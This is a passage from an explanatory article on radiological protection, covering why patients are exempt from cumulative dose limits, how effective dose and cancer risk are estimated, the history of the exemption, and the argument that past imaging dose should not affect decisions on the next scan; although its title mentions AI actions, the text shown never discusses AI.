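# Why patients are exempt from cumulative radiation dose limits, and when AI actions should be governed the same way

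## Radiation dose, its limits and who they cover

Radiological protection is the field concerned with how much ionising radiation people may receive, and on what conditions. Most countries set a legal limit on each person's total dose for radiation workers and the general public, but not for patients. Suppose a nuclear plant worker and a hospital patient have each received 50 millisieverts (mSv) since January, the worker on the job and the patient from four or five CT scans (computed tomography, which builds cross-sectional images from X-rays) of the abdomen and pelvis. Under the international recommendations, the worker has reached the maximum for any single year and must stop work that adds to the dose. The patient may have another scan tomorrow if a doctor judges that it will do more good than harm and the hospital uses no more radiation than the scan needs.

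Those recommendations come from the International Commission on Radiological Protection, or ICRP, an independent charity that the International Congress of Radiology created in 1928. Its current general recommendations are *Publication 103*, from 2007. The commission only advises; international agencies and governments turn its advice into standards and law.

### How dose is measured

The basic physical quantity is the absorbed dose, the energy that radiation deposits per kilogram of tissue. Its unit is the gray (Gy), equal to one joule per kilogram, though doses in medical imaging are mostly measured in milligrays (mGy), or thousandths of a gray. Absorbed dose is reported separately for each organ. A chest CT gives the lungs a substantial dose and the bladder almost none, so a common scale is needed to compare it with a scan of the pelvis.

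Effective dose, in sieverts (Sv) or millisieverts, is that scale. A radiation weighting factor first allows for the kind of radiation, since some kinds do more biological damage than others for the same deposited energy. For X-rays the factor is 1, so a milligray to an organ counts as a millisievert. A tissue weighting factor then scales each organ's dose by its share of the overall harm, and the effective dose is the sum over all organs:

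E = Σ w_T × H_T

Here H_T is the dose to tissue T adjusted for radiation type (the "equivalent dose"), and w_T is the tissue weighting factor. The factors add up to 1. Their current values are given in *Dosimetric quantities and effective dose in medical imaging* (Vano, Frija and colleagues, 2021), a review for doctors from a working group of the European Society of Radiology. They include 0.12 each for red bone marrow, colon, lung, stomach and breast, 0.04 each for bladder, oesophagus, liver and thyroid, and 0.01 each for brain and skin. An X-ray dose of 10 mGy to the lungs alone therefore adds 1.2 mSv to the effective dose, while the same dose to the brain alone adds 0.1 mSv. If every organ received 10 mGy, the effective dose would be 10 mSv.

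Effective dose has to be estimated because no instrument measures it directly. A CT scanner reports the average dose that its current settings would produce inside a standard test cylinder, 16 or 32 cm across. Multiplying that dose by the length of body scanned gives the dose-length product, and multiplying again by a published conversion factor gives an estimate of effective dose. The table gives typical results from Germany, as reported by Vano and colleagues, and how long natural background radiation there (2.1 mSv a year on average) would take to deliver the same dose.

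| Procedure | Typical effective dose (mSv) | Equivalent natural background |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.02 | 3 days |
| Abdominal X-ray | 0.34 | 2 months |
| PET scan in cancer care | 4.6 | 2.2 years |
| Chest CT | 5.1 | 2.4 years |
| Opening a narrowed coronary artery under X-ray guidance | 6.4 | 3 years |
| CT of abdomen and pelvis | 11 | 5.2 years |
| Repair of an aortic aneurysm from inside the vessel | 17 | 8 years |

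A chest CT gives about 250 times the effective dose of a chest X-ray, although both are used to examine the lungs. These dose values are for a procedure and don't account for a patient's sex, age or build. Vano and colleagues warn that the uncertainty in the dose may exceed a factor of five.

### Two kinds of harm

Radiation injures people in two main ways, and the dose limits deal with them differently. Tissue reactions, such as skin burns, occur when radiation kills or disables so many cells that a tissue can no longer function properly. They appear only above a threshold dose and become more severe as the dose rises further. The ICRP judges that no tissue suffers a clinically relevant loss of function at absorbed doses up to about 100 mGy, whether a person receives the dose all at once or as repeated annual exposures.

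Stochastic effects are mainly cancers, which can begin with a mutation in a single cell. They also include heritable disease, for which there is evidence from animal experiments but no direct evidence in the children of exposed people. A larger dose makes stochastic effects more likely but not more severe, so a cancer that follows a dose of 10 mSv is no milder than one that follows 500 mSv.

The direct evidence on cancer is uncertain at doses of around 100 mSv and below. For practical purposes, the ICRP assumes that any additional dose, however small, raises the probability of cancer proportionally. It calls this linear no-threshold (LNT) model a prudent basis for managing risk, but concedes that research is unlikely ever to verify it unambiguously. In a 2005 report, the French Academies argued instead for a practical threshold.

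The model needs a slope, and the main source for it is the long follow-up of people who survived the atomic bombs in Japan. Because many of those survivors received high doses in an instant, the ICRP halves the estimated risk before applying it to low doses and low dose rates. It arrives at 5.5% per sievert for cancer in the whole population and 4.1% for adult workers, with each cancer weighted for how lethal it is and how far it impairs life. Heritable effects add 0.2% and 0.1%. For general use the commission rounds all this to a risk of death of about 5% per sievert. A CT scan of 10 mSv is a hundredth of a sievert, so:

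0.05 per Sv × 0.01 Sv = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives the same figure for a 10 mSv scan and describes the model behind it as conservative. UC Davis' *Adult CT Procedures* (2015), a hospital guide to scan risks, puts the average person's chance of dying from cancer at about 23%. So among 2,000 average people, roughly 460 would die of cancer without any scan, and scanning all 2,000 once at 10 mSv would add one more death on this estimate.

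That extra death is an estimate for the group, so any particular patient's risk may differ from 1 in 2,000. The ICRP says that its risk coefficients are for whole populations, not individuals. One reason is that the coefficient averages over both sexes and all ages. Vano and colleagues report that the lifetime cancer risk per sievert is about twice as high for children under ten as for people in their thirties. For patients in their sixties, the risk from most imaging is about half that of patients in their thirties, and for those in their eighties it is about a tenth. Patients are also not a random sample of the population, because their ages vary by procedure, and many scans irradiate only part of some organs. Even for the standardised reference patient, the true risk could be three times higher or lower than the estimate, so an estimate of 1 in 2,000 could mean a risk anywhere from about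 1 in 670 to 1 in 6,000. Effective dose is useful for comparing types of scan but predicts an individual patient's risk poorly.

Effective doses can also be added together, which makes it possible to calculate a cumulative dose. ICRP guidance from 2021 lists the assumptions this requires: the response to dose is linear without a threshold, a dose received all at once counts the same as one spread out over time (at low doses or low dose rates), and radiation from outside the body counts the same as radiation from material inside it. A worker's annual total depends on these assumptions, as would a patient's.

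### The three principles and the numbers

The ICRP builds its system on three principles, and its online reference work, ICRPaedia, gives their official wording. Justification requires that any decision that changes people's exposure do more good than harm. This includes risks, costs and benefits unrelated to radiation, and the radiation may be a small part of the total. Optimisation requires keeping the likelihood of exposure, the number of people exposed and the size of their doses as low as reasonably achievable, given economic and societal factors. Regulators usually shorten this to ALARA. The ICRP expects planners to balance the harm from exposure against the resources that protection would take, so ALARA does not mean the lowest possible dose.

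Dose limits, the third principle, leave almost no room for judgement, unlike justification and optimisation. They cap the total dose one person receives from all regulated sources in a category, even if each source is justified and optimised. The recommended limit for workers is 20 mSv a year averaged over five years (100 mSv in total), with no more than 50 mSv in any single year. For members of the public it is 1 mSv a year. Natural background radiation does not count towards either limit. If this is the first of the five years, the worker who has received 50 mSv since January can receive no more than another 50 mSv over the remaining four.

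Separate limits protect particular organs from tissue reactions. The limit for a worker's skin, for example, is 500 mSv a year, and ICRPaedia's *Dose limits* lists 20 mSv a year for the lens of the eye, averaged over the same five-year period. The eye limit was 150 mSv in 2007, and the ICRP cut it after reviewing new evidence on tissue reactions. The limits on effective dose are meant instead to keep the risk of cancer below what the commission considers tolerable in planned work. They do not mark a point at which radiation becomes dangerous. Using the nominal coefficient, a worker who received 100 mSv over five years would have an added risk of fatal cancer of about 1 in 200, and one who received 99 mSv would have nearly the same risk.

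Countries can set different limits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian uses of radioactive material, declined to adopt the 20 mSv average when it revised its rules in 1991 and kept a limit of 50 mSv a year for workers. In July 2026 it proposed another revision. The NRC (2026) said the existing limits for workers and the public would stay, but the draft rule would delete the ALARA requirement and let workers exceed certain annual limits if their dose over several years stayed within a ceiling. The proposal still keeps the linear no-threshold model, the American Institute of Physics reported. The US Department of Energy had already dropped ALARA in January, according to the law firm Pillsbury. None of the draft's listed major provisions would create a dose limit for patients.

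### The exemption in law

The principle of dose limits itself exempts patients, since it covers planned exposure situations "other than medical exposure of patients", as quoted in ICRPaedia. Patients are exempt because a dose limit could deny a sick person a diagnosis or treatment whose benefit far outweighs the harm from the radiation. ICRP's *Radiological Protection in Medicine* (2007) states that limits on patients "would often do more harm than good".

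The exemption then passed into the rules that governments follow. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes the main international standards, *Radiation Protection and Safety of Radiation Sources* (2014), which seven other organisations co-sponsor, including the World Health Organization and the European Commission. The IAEA's guidance on these standards for health professionals says that only two of the three principles, justification and optimisation, apply to medical exposure. In the European Union, the 2013 Euratom directive's chapter *System of Radiation Protection* requires member states to write all three principles into national law, but its paragraph on limits ends by saying that "Dose limits shall not apply to medical exposures." The same article requires optimisation for patients to be consistent with the medical purpose of the exposure. In the United States, the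 FDA similarly bases the management of risk from CT and other higher-dose imaging on justification and optimisation.

The circumstances of an exposure determine its category, and therefore which dose limit applies, if any. A radiographer who needs a CT scan has it as a patient, so the scan does not count towards the occupational limit. The IAEA classes a nurse who assists at X-ray-guided procedures as occupationally exposed. For dose limits, it treats a nurse on an ordinary ward where a mobile X-ray machine is occasionally used as a member of the public, with a much lower limit. A casual visitor to someone who has had radioactive treatment is also a member of the public, but a relative who knowingly helps to care for that patient falls under medical exposure.

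Medical exposure also includes the exposure of volunteers in medical research and adults who care for patients, and the rules provide dose constraints for both groups. A dose constraint is a ceiling used in planning for a single source or episode, and exceeding it calls for a review of the arrangements. For adults who care for a patient sent home after treatment with radioactive material, the ICRP considers 5 mSv per episode reasonable and accepts more for the parents of a very sick child. Young children in the same household remain under the public limit of 1 mSv a year. Patients have neither limits nor constraints, because the same person receives the benefit and the harm, and medical need largely determines the dose.

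### What patients have instead

Without a limit, a patient's protection depends on how well doctors and hospitals apply the two remaining principles. The ICRP divides justification in medicine into three levels. The first is whether medicine should use radiation at all, and the commission takes for granted that it should. The second is whether a type of procedure is justified for a stated purpose, such as chest X-rays for people with certain symptoms. Professional bodies, together with health and radiation authorities, judge whether the procedure usually improves diagnosis or treatment, and revisit that judgement as evidence accumulates.

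At the third level, a doctor decides about one patient. Before the exposure, the doctor should check that the information is not already available and that the proposed examination is the best way to get it. For high-dose procedures, the ICRP says the doctor should also consider the alternatives, the patient's characteristics, the expected dose and any available information "on previous or expected examinations or treatment". The wording does not make clear whether earlier examinations matter because their images could make a new scan unnecessary or because of the dose they delivered. In practice, much of this is decided in advance through referral criteria that state which patients should have which scan.

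Optimisation has its own numerical tool, the diagnostic reference level (DRL), a term the ICRP introduced in 1996 (Vaño, Miller and colleagues, 2017, *Diagnostic Reference Levels in Medical Imaging*). To set a DRL, professional bodies and authorities collect the doses that hospitals use for a given examination and choose a percentile of that distribution. They express the DRL in a quantity that the equipment reports, which for CT is the dose-length product or the average dose in a test cylinder. A hospital then compares its own median with the DRL and, if the median is unusually high, reviews its equipment and settings to find out why. A median far below the DRL also calls for a check, because images made with too little radiation may be too poor to use.

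The comparison assesses the hospital's usual practice. Vano and colleagues stress that a DRL is not for judging individual patients, whose doses may properly be higher or lower, and that the priority is always an image good enough for the clinical task. A large patient's scan can need twice the typical dose without breaking any rule. DRLs also don't limit a patient's total dose over time. A patient could have twenty CT scans in a year, each below the DRL for its type, without triggering a review.

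## The case for exempting patients from dose limits

Making an X-ray image requires sending X-rays through the patient, whereas a nuclear plant would run just as well if its workers received no radiation. In its 2007 recommendations, ICRP calls the exposure of patients deliberate and says that the dose "cannot be reduced indefinitely without prejudicing the intended outcome". It argues that the reason for limiting workers' doses doesn't apply to patients, and that a limit would often harm them.

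### Who benefits from the dose

Workers at a nuclear plant and people who live near it take on some risk for the benefit of others. Governments usually decide whether such an activity is justified, and ICRP expects them to look for an overall benefit to society, "not necessarily to each individual". Optimisation doesn't fully protect individuals either, because the plan that works best overall may give a few people much more radiation than the average. ICRP introduced dose constraints in 1990 to reduce that inequity, with the dose limits as a backstop.

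A patient who has a scan receives both the radiation and the benefit. Workers earn wages, but better shielding would lower their dose without lowering their pay. An employer whose staff are close to the limit can also divide the work among more people, whereas a hospital can't divide one patient's scan among several people.

The limit for workers also rests on a judgement about how dangerous a job may be, which has no equivalent in medicine. In 1977 the ICRP defended its limit by comparing radiation work with industries generally regarded as safe, where work killed no more than about 1 employee in 10,000 each year. In 1990 it relied less on this comparison and asked what risk would be barely tolerable over a whole working life, which led to the present average limit of 20 mSv a year. Neither method could set a limit for patients, because the risk worth taking depends on the illness. A 1 in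 2,000 chance of fatal cancer from a 10 mSv scan is not worth taking to investigate a mild, passing stomach ache, but it is well worth taking if the doctor suspects a ruptured aorta.

The commission also points out that medical exposure is voluntary. This is a weaker reason, since workers choose their jobs too. In a January 2007 draft of its report on medicine, ICRP acknowledges that patients usually give little informed consent to low-risk procedures such as a chest X-ray, and that written consent is typical mainly before radiotherapy. An unconscious patient brought in after a car crash cannot consent at all. The exemption therefore depends much more on how the patient benefits than on whether they chose the exposure.

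### How a limit could harm patients

Most people who build up a high dose from imaging do so because they are ill enough to need many scans. A limit would therefore affect the sickest patients first, while a healthy person with an occasional chest X-ray would stay far below it. ICRP notes in the abstract of its report on medicine that patients often have severe or life-threatening conditions that matter more than the radiation.

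Refusing a scan also exposes the patient to other risks, because the doctor must then use a different test, operate with less information or wait to see what happens. For diagnosing appendicitis, according to the draft report from ICRP, CT had largely replaced ultrasound because it was more accurate and depended less on the operator's skill. A patient who had used up a dose allowance would have to rely on ultrasound, with a greater chance of an unnecessary operation or a burst appendix. Sometimes ultrasound or magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), neither of which uses ionising radiation, is good enough, but justification already covers that case.

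Even if the scan goes ahead, too little radiation can spoil it. Many X-ray machines use an antiscatter grid, which absorbs stray X-rays before they can degrade the image. Removing the grid would cut the dose by a factor of two to four. An adult's abdomen scatters a lot of radiation, so ICRP concludes that optimisation there means keeping the grid, because the loss of image quality would outweigh the benefit of the lower dose. Small children scatter less, and ICRP recommends removing the grid for them.

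Radiotherapy is the most extreme case. A course of treatment commonly delivers tens of grays to a tumour to kill it, and no limit meant to keep cancer risk low could allow that. ICRP warns that an overdose of more than 10% will usually bring an unacceptably high risk of severe or fatal complications. It also regards the exposure from an underdose as unjustified, because the patient has the side effects without the cure. Radiotherapists do restrict the dose to healthy organs near the tumour, but mainly to prevent tissue reactions.

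Some medical physicists think hospitals have already gone too far in cutting CT doses. *Dose Exposure vs. Diagnostic Accuracy*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a model that Francesco Ria and Ehsan Samei of Duke University presented in 2025. The model adds the risk from radiation to the risk from a wrong diagnosis. Its inputs include how common the disease is, how often radiologists diagnose it correctly and how much life a patient loses to a wrong diagnosis. Ria ran it on a million simulated patients and found that the risk from a wrong diagnosis exceeded the radiation risk by at least 400%. For typical abdominal CT, the model favoured a higher dose in more than 90% of cases.

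These results come from a simulation and depend on the researchers' assumptions about dose and diagnostic accuracy. The model still needs extensive testing before doctors can use it, and there is little direct evidence of the harm it predicts. Ria said that studies of lung cancer screening report false negative rates of 8% to 15%, but nobody knows how many of these false negatives, if any, are due to low doses. The model does show why a hospital can't judge a dose reduction only by how much radiation it saves.

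### A lymphoma patient under a 100 mSv cap

A worked example helps to show how large the harm from a limit could be. Suppose a patient has a treatable lymphoma, a cancer of the white blood cells, and needs twelve CT scans of 10 mSv each during treatment and follow-up. The total is 120 mSv. If the law capped each patient at 100 mSv, the last two scans could not go ahead. On the ICRP's rounded estimate of 5% per sievert, the risk of fatal cancer avoided would be:

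0.05 per Sv × 0.02 Sv = 0.001, or 0.1%

The dose from the first ten scans is the same either way, so a 1 in 1,000 reduction in risk is all that the patient gains from the cap. The loss depends on two other numbers. Let p be the probability that the last two scans would reveal a relapse that doctors would otherwise find too late. Let b be the amount by which finding it in time lowers the patient's chance of dying from it. The cap does net harm if:

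p × b > 0.001

For example, if timely treatment would lower the chance of death from 60% to 10%, b is 0.5 and the break-even value of p is 0.2%. The cap would then cause more deaths than it prevented if more than 1 in 500 such patients had a relapse that only those scans would catch in time. The table also gives the break-even value for a radiation risk three times the standard estimate, because the true risk could be that high.

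| Reduction in chance of death if doctors find the relapse in time | Break-even probability of a missed relapse, standard risk estimate | Break-even probability, three times the standard risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percentage points | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 10 percentage points | 1% | 3% |
| 2 percentage points | 5% | 15% |

The calculation treats a death from relapse next year as equal to a death from radiation-induced cancer, which usually takes years or decades to develop. Counting years of life lost instead of deaths would lower the break-even values. The values would also be lower for older patients, whose risk from the same dose is smaller, and higher for children, whose risk is greater.

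The case against the cap is much weaker if the last two scans are routine checks on a patient who feels well. Guidelines for aggressive lymphoma advise limiting such scans after successful treatment because they rarely improve survival, so b may be close to zero and the patient would be slightly better off without them. A doctor who followed the justification principle would not order them even without a cap. But the cap would apply equally to a patient who had just found a new lump in the neck, for whom both p and b could be large.

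A hospital might try to meet the cap by reducing the dose of each of the twelve scans to 8.3 mSv. If the images were still good enough at that dose, optimisation would already have required it. Otherwise, all twelve scans would be worse because of a limit that doesn't take the patient's disease into account.

Lawmakers could instead let doctors exceed the cap for a good medical reason. The doctor would then have to decide whether the eleventh scan was likely to do more good than harm, as the principle of justification already requires. The example therefore counts against a fixed ceiling, but much less against a threshold that only prompts a doctor to reconsider.

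### How patients came to be exempt

An early American proposal counted medical X-rays towards a cumulative total. In June 1956, the US National Academy of Sciences (1956) released a report on the biological effects of radiation. According to the draft press release, the academy wanted records of every person's total lifetime exposure. It also recommended limiting the population's average exposure to the reproductive glands to 10 roentgens between conception and age 30, on top of natural background. For X-rays, one roentgen corresponds to roughly 10 mGy in soft tissue. The academy estimated that medical and dental X-rays were already giving the average American about three roentgens, or 30% of the limit.

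The limit was an average for the whole population, so it would not have required a doctor to turn away any particular patient. The academy asked only that doctors and dentists reduce their use of X-rays as far as medical necessity allowed. A later academy report credited the 1956 work with introducing the regulation of average population doses based on genetic risk to future generations.

This concern about heredity made medical X-rays harder to exempt. If an X-ray of the pelvis damages a patient's reproductive cells, the patient gets the diagnosis but the patient's descendants may suffer the harm. The argument that the same person receives both the benefit and the harm therefore doesn't apply to heritable damage. That argument has become stronger as estimates of heritable risk have fallen to a small fraction of the estimated cancer risk.

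The proposal for lifetime records quickly ran into practical problems. In *Gonadal Dose in Roentgen Examinations*, a US Atomic Energy Commission paper, Blatz and Lowder considered who might keep the records. If each radiologist and dentist did, someone would have to gather a lifetime of entries from many offices whenever a patient needed the total. A central agency would need a very large staff. Blatz and Lowder thought leaving the record with the patient was the least objectionable choice. New York's radiological society was planning a card on which doctors could enter each examination and its estimated dose.

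The doses were also uncertain. Blatz and Lowder found that published figures for the dose to the ovaries from X-rays of the fallopian tubes ranged from 200 to 25,000 milliroentgens. Some dentists objected to the idea, and the president of New York's dental society complained that the academy had needlessly frightened hundreds of patients. The United States never set up a national register of this kind.

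Standard-setters then treated medical exposure separately. In its 1958 recommendations, the ICRP suggested a genetic dose limit for the population of 5 rem (50 mSv) from sources other than natural background, plus the lowest practicable contribution from medicine. The US Federal Radiation Council, which advised the president, also set a limit of 5 rem over 30 years, excluding medical radiation. The ICRP kept medical exposure separate in its 1966 recommendations as well.

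Radiation workers, meanwhile, had a lifetime allowance that grew with age. Under the ICRP's 1958 recommendations, the maximum accumulated dose in rem was:

D = 5 × (N − 18)

Here N is the worker's age in years. A 30-year-old could have accumulated up to 60 rem, or 600 mSv, and a 50-year-old up to 1,600 mSv. A worker with a low past dose could receive more than 5 rem in a year, within the cumulative total and a separate quarterly limit. The ICRP replaced the formula with an annual limit of 50 mSv in 1977, but US regulations kept the formula until they were revised in 1991. The current five-year average applies the same idea over a shorter period.

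The 1977 recommendations also explained the exemption in terms close to today's. Patients benefit directly from their own exposure, so the numerical limits are not appropriate for them. In 1990 the commission added that once a procedure is justified and its dose optimised, a limit might be to the patient's detriment. According to ICRP, the 1990 text still recommended considering softer restrictions, such as dose constraints or investigation levels, for some common diagnostic procedures, with room for higher doses where sound clinical judgement called for them. In 1996 the commission separated diagnostic reference levels from constraints, and by 2007 it considered both constraints and limits inappropriate for patients. It began reviewing its general recommendations in 2021, but the 2007 exemption stands until it adopts a replacement.

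### Carers, volunteers and people without symptoms

If patients are exempt because they benefit from their own exposure, people who receive medical radiation for someone else's sake should have more protection. The rules for research volunteers fit this reasoning. Healthy volunteers may swallow a radioactive tracer so that scientists can study how the body handles a drug, with no medical benefit to themselves. ICRP calls for a free and informed choice, review by an ethics committee and a dose constraint based on the study's value to society. Its 2007 recommendations set the constraint below 0.1 mSv for a study of minor benefit and at 1 to 10 mSv for one of moderate benefit. Only a study of substantial benefit can justify more than 10 mSv, the dose of a single scan in the lymphoma example.

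Carers are a harder case. ICRP acknowledges that a woman benefits from looking after her husband following his radioactive treatment, but still recommends the 5 mSv constraint for her, both to limit inequity and because no dose limit protects carers. Unlike her husband, she can often lower her dose without making his treatment less effective, by sitting further away or spending less time close to him. However, ICRP's *Information for healthcare providers* suggests that a higher dose may be appropriate for an elderly person who wants to care for a sick spouse.

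Pregnancy is the hardest case for the argument that one person receives both benefit and harm. A foetus has no illness for the scan to diagnose, and ICRP assumes that its lifetime cancer risk from radiation is similar to that of a young child. ICRP recommends keeping the additional dose to a pregnant worker's foetus to about 1 mSv for the rest of the pregnancy. It sets no such figure for a pregnant patient, because when an examination is medically indicated, the risk to the mother of going without it is almost always greater than the possible harm to the foetus. ICRP adds that foetal doses from routine imaging are generally below 20 mSv, and that doctors should use ultrasound or MRI if these will answer the question. Since the mother and the foetus don't share the benefit and the harm equally, the exemption here depends on the danger of going without the scan.

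People screened without symptoms can benefit, but most of them don't have the disease. The ICRP applies no dose limit or constraint to them and relies on a stricter test of justification. It considers screening a population unjustified unless the expected advantages make up for the costs and the radiation. The ICRP says this judgement should consider how well the test finds disease and whether doctors can treat what it finds. In its 2007 draft, the ICRP accepted mammography for certain groups but found no scientific support for the growing use of CT to screen people without symptoms, some of whom arranged their own scans. Low-dose CT has since become an accepted screening test for long-term heavy smokers.

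Repeated screening can give healthy people large cumulative doses. The draft describes someone who has a whole-body CT scan every year for 30 years, starting at age 45. At 10 to 100 mGy a scan, their tissues would accumulate 300 to 3,000 mGy, a range in which studies of exposed people have found more cancer. The argument that a limit would hurt the sickest patients doesn't apply to this person, who may never have been ill. The ICRP's system has no cumulative limit that would end the yearly scans, so if they are unjustified, the remedy under that system is to stop offering them.

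Some examinations mainly serve somebody other than the person examined, such as an insurer that wants an X-ray before issuing a policy. ICRP considers examinations for insurance, employment or legal purposes unjustified without a clinical reason, unless they are expected to yield useful information about the person's health or support an important criminal investigation. Doctors also order scans to protect themselves against malpractice claims, and ICRP acknowledges that these may benefit the patient only marginally. The person scanned still counts as a patient and so has no dose limit, even though much of the benefit goes to the doctor.

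## The case for ignoring past dose when deciding on the next scan

Patients are exempt from dose limits, but a hospital could still expect its doctors to hesitate before scanning someone who has already had 20 CTs. Several professional societies consider that hesitation a mistake. They want doctors to use what earlier scans found but ignore how much radiation those scans delivered.

### The joint statement of 2021

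The American College of Radiology (ACR), the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM) and the Health Physics Society, an American society of radiation safety specialists, issued a joint statement in August 2021. They say the decision to perform an imaging exam should rest on clinical grounds, including the results of earlier imaging, "and not on the dose from prior imaging-related radiation exposures" (AAPM, 2021). They warn in particular that care could suffer if doctors, hospitals or regulators acted on cumulative effective dose, the sum of a patient's effective doses over a stated period. Five other organisations, including the Radiological Society of North America, endorsed the statement.

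AAPM already held much the same view in 2017, when its guidance on dose-monitoring software, *AAPM medical physics practice guideline 6.a*, advised against basing decisions about later procedures on a patient's summed doses. The 2021 statement was a response to a call three months earlier from the IAEA and several other bodies, which wanted doctors to have dose information from past procedures when they could foresee a series of scans.

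AAPM gives its detailed reasoning in *Proper Use of Radiation Dose Metric Tracking for Patients Undergoing Medical Imaging*, a list of frequently asked questions (FAQ) that accompanies the statement and was revised in July 2024. The FAQ limits the position to stochastic effects, meaning cancer. Skin injury is different because a second exposure can reach the tissue underneath before the outer layers have recovered from the first. Long X-ray-guided procedures occasionally injure skin, so for these the FAQ considers it reasonable to check the patient's dose over the previous two or three months.

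The UK Health Security Agency and the British Institute of Radiology (BIR) sided with the American societies in July 2023. In their statement (BIR, 2023), they support basing the decision to scan on clinical need rather than past dose, except when doctors plan several high-dose procedures on the same part of the body within a short time and expect tissue reactions.

AAPM's sunset date for the joint statement is 31 December 2026. In July 2026 AAPM still listed the statement with its original wording under a new number, and listed no renewal or replacement. The sunset date may make little practical difference, since the same list included two other statements whose dates had passed in 2024 and 2025.

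### Why the next scan adds the same risk

The argument starts from the LNT model, in which cancer risk rises in proportion to dose. Let a be the risk per unit of dose, D the dose a patient has already received and d the dose of the next scan. The next scan then adds:

a × (D + d) − a × D = a × d

The past dose D cancels out, so the scan is worth having if its benefit exceeds a × d, leaving aside cost and other side effects.

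Suppose two patients of the same age and sex come to hospital with suspected appendicitis. One has never had a CT, and the other has had 20, averaging 9 mSv each, for a total effective dose of 180 mSv. The table uses the ICRP's rounded estimate of 5% per sievert and assumes that the next CT will also give 9 mSv.

| | No earlier CT | 20 earlier CTs |
|---|---|---|
| Dose so far | 0 mSv | 180 mSv |
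| Risk of fatal cancer from CT so far | 0% | 0.9% |
| Risk of fatal cancer from CT after the next scan | 0.045% | 0.945% |
| Risk added by the next scan | 0.045% | 0.045% |

The second patient has a much higher risk both before and after the scan, but the scan adds about 1 in 2,200 to each patient's risk. If an accurate diagnosis would help both equally, a doctor who scans the first has no reason to refuse to scan the second. Brunger and Kendall (2024) make the same comparison in *Review of Radiation Dose Metric Tracking for Patients*, although they go on to argue against the societies' position. The FAQ applies the reasoning to a patient's fiftieth scan as well as the first, and to children, who are more sensitive to radiation. A child has a larger value of a, but D still cancels out.

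*Expert panel on monitoring radiation doses from recurrent medical diagnostic procedures* (Frush, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) collects the views of specialists who took part in a 2021 webinar. One of them, Ioannis Sechopoulos, is a medical physicist at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands who chaired the group that wrote the original FAQ. He thinks people often confuse the question of whether diagnostic imaging doses cause cancer at all, which he regards as unsettled, with the question of whether earlier scans make the next one more dangerous. Under the linear model, these doses can cause cancer, but the risk added by a scan doesn't depend on the scans before it.

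Sechopoulos goes slightly too far in concluding that if a patient's first CT had a favourable balance of benefit and risk, the fifth and tenth will have the same balance as long as they are clinically appropriate. The model holds only the risk constant, while the benefit depends on what the doctor needs to find out each time. Even the risk per scan falls as an adult gets older, so for many patients with long imaging histories the next scan is less dangerous than the first.

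In a 2011 paper in the *American Journal of Roentgenology*, Daniel Durand, a radiologist then at Johns Hopkins, argued that each further scan adds the same absolute risk but a smaller relative risk, according to Health Imaging's summary. If both appendicitis patients began with the average 23% chance of dying from cancer, the next scan would raise the first patient's existing risk by about 1 part in 510 and the second patient's by about 1 part in 530. This difference is tiny, and the decision depends on the absolute risk the scan adds, which is the same for both patients.

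Durand also argued that a high past dose is, if anything, a reason to scan. Doctors are usually more willing to look for cancer in people who are more likely to have it, whatever the cause. But on the figures above, 20 CTs add less than one percentage point to the lifetime risk of fatal cancer, so the added risk would rarely change a decision. It would also affect the benefit of the scan, which the formula leaves to the doctor's judgment.

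### Sunk costs and the gambler's fallacy

A doctor may hesitate over the second patient, despite the simple arithmetic, because of the sunk-cost fallacy, which is letting an unrecoverable loss influence a choice about the future. Eisenberg and colleagues proposed this explanation in a 2012 paper that Brunger and Kendall cite. The second patient's 0.9% risk is a sunk cost, since refusing the next CT would avoid a further 0.045% but leave the 0.9% unchanged.

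David Larson, a Stanford radiologist who also contributed to the paper by Frush and colleagues, calls the hesitation "akin to" this fallacy. The qualification is apt because in the usual examples past spending makes people carry on, as when someone sits through a bad film after paying for the ticket, whereas here past radiation makes the doctor stop. The mistake is the same, because the past loss doesn't change with the option the person chooses. When the joint statement came out, Larson described a patient's previous care as "water under the bridge", according to ACR's *Disputed EHR Dose Levels Could Keep Patients From Getting Necessary Imaging Exams* (2021).

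Eisenberg and two colleagues later compared the doctor with a fisherman who decides each day whether to go out. Suppose each trip carries a 1 in 2,000 chance of drowning. A fisherman who has come home safely 20 times faces the same danger tomorrow as a neighbour going out for the first time. If the expected catch justifies the trip for the neighbour, it justifies it for him too, and staying ashore would not undo the risks he has already taken.

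The other proposed explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that earlier results change the odds of an independent event. After three heads in a row, many people expect tails, although the chance is still 50%. Colin Walsh and Dara Murphy, who worked at two Dublin hospitals, applied the idea to CT in a January 2014 editorial in the *British Journal of Radiology*. They accepted that five scans carry more risk than one, but argued that a doctor considering the fifth scan makes an error by weighing the risk of all five. "Justifying a fifth CT scan should not be confused with justifying five CT scans," they wrote.

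A doctor who commits the gambler's fallacy wrongly believes that the next scan is more dangerous for the second appendicitis patient. A doctor can commit the sunk-cost fallacy without making that mistake, knowing that the scan adds a 0.045% risk for either patient but still feeling that the second has had enough radiation. Better teaching about probability might correct the gambler's fallacy but wouldn't necessarily correct the sunk-cost fallacy.

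The coin and the fisherman are imperfect analogies for a patient. The fisherman knows he survived his earlier trips, but a patient may not learn for decades whether an earlier scan started a cancer. Walsh addressed this in a 2016 conference talk covered by Radiology Business' *RSNA 2016*. He said that if an earlier scan has already caused a cancer, refusing the next scan won't undo it. If it hasn't, which is far more likely, the earlier exposure has no bearing on the next one. This reasoning assumes that a scan either causes a cancer or does nothing. It would fail if a scan could leave cells partly damaged and more vulnerable to a later dose, but the FAQ says no known mechanism makes cancer risk from imaging behave that way.

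Walsh also gave an example in which the fallacy affects how a hospital allocates MRI appointments. These are often scarce, and a hospital might give a patient priority because of earlier CTs. Under the linear model, a patient who gets the appointment avoids a risk of a × d, regardless of past dose. If two patients have equal medical needs and the hospital wants to prevent as many cancers as possible, it should favour the younger one, for whom a is larger.

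### Practical objections to a running total

The societies also doubt that a hospital can produce a meaningful total for one patient. The FAQ says that effective dose doesn't measure an individual's risk, even when software calculates it for a specific patient. The objection is sound, but it also applies to a single scan. The 9 mSv from one CT is no better a guide to a patient's risk than a total of 180 mSv.

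Mahadevappa Mahesh, a medical physicist at Johns Hopkins who chaired ACR's medical physics commission, told ACR in an interview that a cumulative effective dose makes no sense for a patient who has a head CT and later an abdominal CT. He is right about any single organ, since the abdominal scan gives the brain almost no dose. But under the ICRP's assumptions, the patient's overall cancer risk does rise with the sum of the doses, just as a worker's does.

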